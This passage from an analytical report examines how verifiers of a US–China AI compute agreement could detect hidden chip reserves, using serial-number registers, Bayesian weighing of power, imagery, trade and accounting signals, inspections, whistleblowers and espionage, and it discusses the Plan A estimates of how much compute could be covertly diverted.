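Revenue-based estimates have errors far larger than 0.15 percent. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year. Late in the year, the research firm Omdia estimated that Meta had bought 224,000. Meta never confirmed either number, and Epoch AI warns that the company may have changed its plans. The difference of 116,000 chips, for one well-known buyer in one year, is larger than the reserve the verifier is looking for. In the worked example of an NVIDIA quarter, varying only the prices within a plausible range changed the total by 7 or 8 percent in either direction. An overall error of 5 percent would be a good result, but it could hide 33 reserves the size of the example.

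Adding up more quarters of the same data shrinks the random error relative to the total, but it doesn't correct a price estimate that is 5 percent too low, which makes the count too high in every quarter it covers. More checks also produce more false alarms. If inspectors check 50 holders four times a year at a 5 percent false alarm rate, they get about ten false alarms a year.

The balance works much better for a single holder than for a country. For a company with 1 million H100e, a standard error of 3 percent is enough to reveal 100,000 missing. For a country with 2.7 million, the standard error has to be 1.1 percent to reveal the same number, and published estimates for China differ by a factor of more than two. Megaspeed is about the ideal size for this check. Its gap was 37 percent, so a verifier could have been off by 10 percent and still noticed it.

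### Serial numbers instead of dollars

Chip makers could give the verifier the serial number of every chip they have shipped. The verifier would cross off the ones that appear in the parties' registers, freight records or scrap certificates, and would no longer need an estimate based on prices, networking shares and H100e conversions. The list would also give each missing chip's first buyer and delivery date, so inspectors would know where to start asking. Duplicates would be obvious, including rented chips that both owner and tenant had declared.

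Inspectors could look into the remaining errors one at a time. If clerks mistyped one serial number in a thousand, a register of 20 million chips would contain 20,000 mismatches. Most would be easy to resolve, because each wrong number would closely resemble one on the makers' list. A hidden reserve of 100,000 H100s would leave 100,000 numbers on the makers' list with no close match in the register.

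Unrecorded scrap would become the weak point. If owners threw away 1 percent of 20 million chips a year without records, 200,000 chips would be missing for innocent reasons, twice as many as in the example reserve. The draft treaty's rule that broken chips stay on the register until inspectors have overseen their destruction would deal with this for chips scrapped after the agreement, but not for those discarded before it.

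A register entry also shows only that someone reported a number. Inspectors would have to read the numbers electronically from a sample of running chips to avoid being fooled by replicas like those in the Supermicro case. The comparison can't be more reliable than the makers' list, which may be incomplete, as NVIDIA's sales count for Megaspeed reportedly was. Huawei's list would come from a company in one of the states under inspection, and if its factories never recorded a chip, inspectors would have no number to look for.

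## Combining the signals and estimating what stays hidden

A list of missing serial numbers, an unexplained load and a row of cooling towers can each have an innocent explanation. A verifier with several such clues needs a way to weigh them together. The usual method starts with the odds that a hidden reserve exists before any clue comes in, then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio for each clue:

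$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times LR_1 \times LR_2 \times \dots$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a hidden reserve exists than if it does not. Suppose a method has a 60 percent chance of raising an alarm if there is a reserve and 10 percent if there isn't. An alarm then has a ratio of 60/10, or 6. The absence of an alarm has a ratio of 40/90, or about 0.44, so it cuts the odds of a reserve by a bit more than half. An observation with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

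### Five signals and three forms of reserve

The probabilities below are invented, because nobody has measured them for AI chips, but they follow the pattern of the evidence. Power and imagery work well for detecting a large data center and hardly at all for small sites, while purchases leave much the same traces wherever the chips end up. The probability of detection from parts is lower for the warehouse because stored chips need no switches or cables.

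| Chance of an alarm | No reserve | One data center | 100 sites | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 10% | 60% | 15% | 10% |
| Imagery | 10% | 80% | 15% | 10% |
| Parts | 20% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Trade | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Accounts | 20% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Suppose the verifier starts with a 5 percent suspicion that a state has hidden 100,000 H100e, which is odds of 1 to 19. If all five signals raise an alarm and the reserve would be in a single data center, the combined ratio is

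$$6 \times 8 \times 2 \times 2 \times 1.5 = 288,$$

and the odds become 288 to 19, or a probability of 94 percent. The table repeats the calculation for the other forms, and for the case where all five signals stay quiet.

| | One data center | 100 sites | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined ratio, five alarms | 288 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| Probability of a reserve | 94% | 42% | 19% |
| Combined ratio, no alarms | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
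| Probability of a reserve | 0.3% | 2.3% | 2.9% |

Even if all five alarms go off, the probability that the warehouse exists is only 19 percent, because two of them would go off whether or not it existed.

### Signals with a common cause

The 94 percent is too high because multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent once we know whether a reserve exists, and power and imagery are not. An ordinary data center missing from the records would trigger both signals, and so would a chemical plant with its own substation and cooling towers.

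If the two false alarms were independent, they would occur together 1 percent of the time. But if four out of five false power alarms come with a false imagery alarm, both occur 8 percent of the time. If a real hidden data center sets off both alarms 55 percent of the time, the ratio for the pair is 55/8, or about 7, rather than the 48 given by simple multiplication. The combined ratio then falls from 288 to 41, and the probability from 94 to 68 percent.

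Signals from trade records and accounts can overlap too, because a seller who enters a false customer in its ledger will probably put the same name on the customs form. If those two alarms together have a ratio of 2 instead of 3, the probability drops again, to 59 percent. Analysts should group signals that could share a cause and give each group a single ratio, since ten images of the same roof, for example, give little more evidence than one.

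Splitting up a reserve or switching it off also weakens the power and heat signals together, so imagery is a poor check on power records in most cases. It is useful when a site generates its own electricity, because that can keep the electricity out of power records but doesn't hide the heat.

### What finding nothing is worth

A verifier normally doesn't know which form a reserve would take. Suppose the initial 5 percent probability of a reserve is divided equally among the three forms, and none of the five signals indicates one. The likelihood ratio for the data center is then about 0.08, after accounting for the overlap between power and imagery. The average ratio across the three forms is 0.37, so the probability of a reserve falls from 5 percent to 1.9 percent.

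This is somewhat reassuring, but mainly because it makes a reserve in a single data center less likely. If a reserve exists even though the searches found nothing, the chance that it is in a warehouse has risen from 33 to 52 percent, and the chance that it is in a single data center has fallen to 8 percent. Better satellites would hardly help, because even a search that never missed a large data center would only lower the total probability of a hidden reserve to 1.7 percent.

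An owner who understands the detection methods would also choose the form of reserve they are least able to detect, so dividing the suspicion equally among the forms is probably too generous. For a stored reserve, reassurance can come only from records of parts, trade and accounts. If the state makes its own chips and controls those records, their ratios move toward 1, and finding nothing is almost no evidence against a stored reserve.

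Rival governments are unlikely to agree on the initial probability that a reserve exists, either. With the corrected ratio of 41, five alarms would raise one government's estimate from 1 percent to 29 percent and another's from 20 percent to 91 percent, even if both calculated correctly. To agree, they need an observation so improbable without a reserve that their initial estimates no longer matter.

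### From suspicion to proof

An inspection can supply strong evidence of a hidden reserve. Suppose inspectors who visit the right building would recognize a reserve 90 percent of the time. Suppose also that a clerical error or similar accident would leave an innocent state with 12,500 undeclared servers in one place once in a thousand times, though even that seems high. Such a finding would then be 900 times as likely if the state were hiding a reserve as if it were innocent, which is enough to raise a 1 percent suspicion to 90 percent with no other evidence.

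The difficulty with inspections is getting access to the site. In a challenge inspection, one party names a site and the other has to open it. A state with a reserve would probably refuse or delay, but an innocent one might too, for example if the building is a military laboratory. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that each side would have to trust the other not to use inspections to collect intelligence. If states with a reserve refuse 80 percent of requests and innocent ones refuse 30 percent, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.7.

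Baker and colleagues describe a way around this, taken from nuclear nonproliferation. An agreement can make refusing entry a violation, and the other parties can presume that the refusal conceals a worse one, so they don't have to prove that the chips exist. But an innocent state with real secrets must then either expose them or accept the penalty, so a request for entry should probably require more than a hunch. The parties could use the combined odds to agree in advance on how strong the evidence must be before one of them can demand entry.

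Interviews with technicians, managers and contractors work best when inspectors can compare the answers. For example, an electrician might remember wiring a hall for 10 MW that a manager calls an office. Interviews have precedents and need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues are unsure how effective they would be, because that depends on how well accomplices lie. Better lie detection might help, though the researchers warn that governments could abuse it.

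A whistleblower can give the location of a reserve that no instrument could find. Baker and colleagues want narrowly scoped, non-public programs that encourage staff to come forward, and rate them as relatively simple and ready to use. Rewards should bring in more tips, including invented ones, so a tip alone may not be strong evidence. A tip that inspectors can check is much stronger. For example, if an informant photographs a server whose serial number is on the manufacturer's list but in no register, the photograph links a missing chip to a location.

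National intelligence agencies can investigate without anyone's permission, which is why IFP recommends that they develop their own means of monitoring AI computing. But an agency that is certain because of one well-placed source may be unable to show its evidence without exposing that person. Baker and colleagues list as one drawback that third parties have trouble checking what intelligence agencies report.

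AI itself may change how well spying works. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that human sources will matter more because AI will make technical collection cheap, flood analysts with disinformation and noise, and possibly weaken the security of electronic communications. It also notes that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will meet their sources, which would make those sources harder to recruit and run.

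### Three ways to divide the work

Baker and colleagues organize verification into six layers. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that record quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence. They think each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully built. They treat satellite images and open sources only as supplements because these are less robust. The invented numbers above are consistent with this for small sites and warehouses, but not for a large data center.

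The technical layers mostly address what known chips are doing. A chip can log its work, but inspectors can't read the log if they don't know where the chip is. Detecting a hidden reserve therefore depends largely on the three human layers, which are whistleblowing, interviews and espionage. These are less independent than they appear in a list of six layers, because a state can weaken all three by confining the secret to a small, loyal group.

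Suppose a loosely run project has a 30 percent chance of escaping each human layer, a tightly run one has a 90 percent chance, and a verifier thinks the two are equally likely. Each layer then misses 60 percent of projects on average, and cubing that rate suggests that 22 percent would escape all three layers. The correct figure is 38 percent, because tightly run projects, which make up nearly all the escapes, are likely to get past every layer.

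Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and domestic police lead the search for existing chips, combining supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, open sources, power monitoring, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. Their draft treaty also gives special weight to independent efforts by the United States and China, because neither country would be satisfied with an international body's assurances alone. Chips that are found would go into monitored facilities, where inspectors would have continuing physical access.

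Wasil and colleagues (2024) sort the methods by how much consent they need. Remote sensing needs little or none from the suspected state, inspections need its approval, and location reports from chips need rules about hardware. This order is the most practical one for a verifier facing an uncooperative state because it shows which methods remain available if the state refuses.

The proposals differ partly because they are meant to detect operations of different sizes. Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of chips running for several months, which takes a sizable staff. Scher and colleagues want to find anything above 16 H100e, which could be two or three servers in a back room and may involve only a couple of people. Human sources should be much better at detecting the larger operation. The proposals differ less on readiness. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get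 around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, while the human layers could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation.

### How much could a state divert before a deal?

The most specific public estimate of what would stay hidden comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a proposal for a verified deal between the United States and China. Its supplement on covert projects, quoted in a July 2026 discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates with 80 percent confidence that if China began diverting chips one year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million H100 equivalents.

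The estimate assumes that China diverts chips competently, that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently, and that the effort lasts one year. It counts only unambiguous evidence, so the United States may well have suspicions that don't count. Much of what outsiders know about actual smuggling would not meet that standard. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips, for instance, are still in dispute. A government that acted on weaker evidence would catch more diversion but also make more false accusations.

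*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) describes the plan's three steps for finding the rest. First, the two governments take joint control of new supply by ordering chip companies and factories to sell only to licensed customers and sending auditors to check. They then locate existing chips, most of which are in data centers too large to hide. Customer records from NVIDIA, TSMC and others should lead to the remainder. Finally, the owners move the chips to licensed data centers that both sides can inspect.

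Alexander, who helped write the scenario, reports that the AI Futures Project expects to track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. That leaves 1.5 percent untracked, which looks inconsistent with a range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent. He most likely rounded the pessimistic end of the range, and elsewhere he writes "at least 98.5%".

The 1.5 percent is also unrelated to the median of 1.5 million. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029, and the table compares that with the 31 million that may exist now.

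| Share of the world's capacity | Of 31 million H100e | Of 200 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (low end) | 31,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.75% | 230,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1.4% (high end) | 430,000 | 2.8 million |
| 1.5% (Alexander's remainder) | 470,000 | 3 million |

So the median is about 0.75 percent of the scenario's total. The running example's 100,000 H100e is 0.3 percent of today's stock, well within the range, but only 0.05 percent of the stock in 2029, which is below the low end. By then, if the estimate is right, China could very probably hide a reserve of that size.

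Alexander applies the 98.5 percent figure to all existing chips in one place and to China's chips in another. If China had a tenth of the world's capacity, or 20 million H100e in the scenario, 1.5 percent of its chips would be 300,000, while the median reserve of 1.5 million would be 7.5 percent. A reader who took "98.5 percent of China's chips" literally would therefore underestimate the median reserve by a factor of five.

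In the same discussion, a reply defending the plan describes the 1.5 million as "before accounting for detection", although the estimate already excludes diversion that leaves unambiguous evidence. Both can be true if they refer to different periods. China might divert the chips from the supply chain unnoticed but be detected later, when it builds a site, recruits staff and runs the chips for years. On that reading, 1.5 million is what China could start with, and the amount still secret five years later should be smaller on average. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has only about 500,000 H100e.

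Epoch AI's median estimate is that 480,000 H100e of chips were smuggled to China in 2025 alone, or 2.4 percent of a world stock of roughly 20 million. If authorities and journalists detected a quarter of those chips, the rest amounted to 1.8 percent of the world stock, which is above the high end of the Plan A range. The AI Futures Project is therefore assuming that American enforcement will improve substantially, which may be reasonable for a government about to sign such a deal.

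A one-year head start may also be too short. Ilie (2026), in *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia*, relays a report that China's spy agency has run a secret campaign for years to help Chinese companies obtain advanced chips. If so, China already has the networks for a larger diversion and would not need to build them in the last year before a deal.

*Additional research for Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, describes its numbers as a current best guess. It reports that team members had different intuitions while writing, and it lists covert projects as an area where more work could significantly improve the analysis.

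### Would spies find it?

Some participants in the debate think there is a more than 70 percent chance that espionage would expose any large covert project. They doubt that anyone except the United States or China could hide 100,000 chips, and suspect that governments frightened enough of AI to sign a deal would not try.

There is some historical support for this. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* recounts how spies passed the plutonium bomb design and information about uranium enrichment from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union despite wartime secrecy. Most of them acted from ideology. American counterintelligence was divided among several agencies, and the project could not be selective about the experts it hired. A hidden AI project might face a similar hiring problem, since few people can run a very large training cluster, but a store of chips would not because it needs guards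 more than experts.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a secret weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected violations but learned the program's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The case shows that a closed state can keep a large workforce quiet for well over a decade, and that other governments can suspect violations during that time without having proof. The treaty had no inspections, so violations of an AI agreement with inspections should be easier to detect.

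The two cases also differ because Soviet spies stole designs from a project they already knew about, while a verifier has to discover that a project exists, with no list of its employees and no obvious place to look. A 70 percent chance of exposure seems plausible for a project that employs thousands and runs for many years, but much too high for 100,000 chips in a military depot.

Friedman argues that the plan's verification still depends on trust, although supporters call it "trustless", meaning that it works even if each side expects the other to cheat. He says the parties must trust the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the rules of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. The plan seeks declarations covering about 99 percent of the world's AI computing, and he notes that, by the project's own assessment, many of the essential systems don't exist yet.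 Monitoring also can't give either state a reason to stay in the agreement when leaders or the balance of power change.

He is right about the initial declarations. An independent count of factory output can test them, but an error in the count becomes an error in the baseline. His objection is less damaging to the plan as a whole, because arms control has always required some trust, and the plan should be compared with having no verification.

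### A fixed reserve becomes more capable

Chips in use gain as much from better training methods as stored ones do, but some of them fail, and a covert project can't easily buy replacements. Suppose an owner loses 10 percent of the running chips each year. After five years 59 percent are left. If computing needs fall by a factor of three each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, then 100,000 H100e could do after five years what would have taken

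$$100{,}000 \times 0.9^5 \times 3^5 \approx 14\ \text{million H100e}$$

at the start. If an agreement slowed the yearly gain to an assumed factor of 1.3, the result would be about 220,000. The rate of improvement therefore matters far more than the failure rate, and more than a moderate error in the size of the reserve.

The designers of Plan A accept this, and try to slow research on algorithms while letting the declared chip stock grow. *Additional research for Plan A* explains in a reply to a reader that algorithms spread to covert projects but chips don't, so if most progress comes from adding monitored chips, a secret project with a fixed number of chips falls further behind. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a state using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain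 a decisive advantage.

The plan also makes research public, so any breakthrough reaches the covert project immediately. One reader calculates that 1.5 million H100e provide at least 1.5 million petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second) and assumes that one petaflop is enough to run the equivalent of a human brain. On that assumption, the hidden chips could run well over a million such minds. Nobody knows how much computing a brain-like AI would need, but if the figure is anywhere near a petaflop, a reserve that is a tiny share of the world's total can still be large enough to be dangerous.

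The AI researcher Tom Davidson, cited in *Additional research for Plan A*, worries that letting the stock of declared chips grow adds "dry tinder", computing capacity that its owners could turn to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. An agreement that limited chips instead would avoid this, but hidden chips would then be a larger share of the total. Both kinds of agreement would still require an estimate of how many chips are hidden.

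Alexander expects that within a few decades, a university-sized cluster will be able to train a dangerous AI. Anyone could then hide a few such clusters, and an agreement designed on the assumption that some parties will cheat would no longer work. If computing needs keep falling by a factor of three a year, that point would probably come within one decade.

### Tracking from the factory or searching later

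The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) names two ways to use hardware for verification: controlling its movement and changing its design. Both begin before a chip reaches its owner. A simple calculation shows how much starting early helps compared with searching for chips afterwards.

Suppose the world starts with 100,000 hidden H100e and produces 28 million a year, four times NVIDIA's estimated output in its latest quarter. Suppose also that evaders divert 1 percent of production, or 280,000 a year, without tracking, and 0.1 percent, or 28,000 a year, with tracking from the factory. The 1 percent rate is not extreme, since Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is about 3 percent of the stock at the end of 2025. At the end of each year, a search finds some share of everything still hidden.

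| Hidden after three years | No search | Search finds 10% a year | Search finds 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tracking | 940,000 | 756,000 | 258,000 |
| Tracking | 184,000 | 141,000 | 37,000 |

Tracking alone leaves fewer hidden chips than a search that finds half of them every year. This result depends on the assumption that tracking cuts diversion tenfold, which might be too optimistic for a state with its own chip factories. But it seems at least as optimistic to assume that a search finds half of a dispersed or stored reserve each year. Without a search, the advantage of tracking grows with time, because the hidden total rises by 28,000 chips a year with tracking and 280,000 without it.

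Tracking does nothing about the 100,000 chips hidden at the start. After three years without a search, they make up more than half of the tracked total, so most of the inspectors and informants should go to the search at the start of an agreement.

If an agreement also limited production, the figures in both rows of the table would fall toward the number of chips already hidden. If production stopped completely, there would be no new chips to track, and detection would depend entirely on the search. Old, unregistered chips would therefore matter most under a strict freeze, and their owner would gain the most from rising efficiency.

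The starting amount depends on when the records begin, and the Plan A estimate mostly concerns diversion in the last year before a deal. Even before a treaty, governments could require chip makers to keep complete lists of serial numbers, so that inspectors wouldn't have to reconstruct them later. At NVIDIA's current output, each month without such records adds more than two million H100e that inspectors would later have to trace. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues more generally that research and policy changes made now would reduce the cost of later agreements and ease the security concerns around them.
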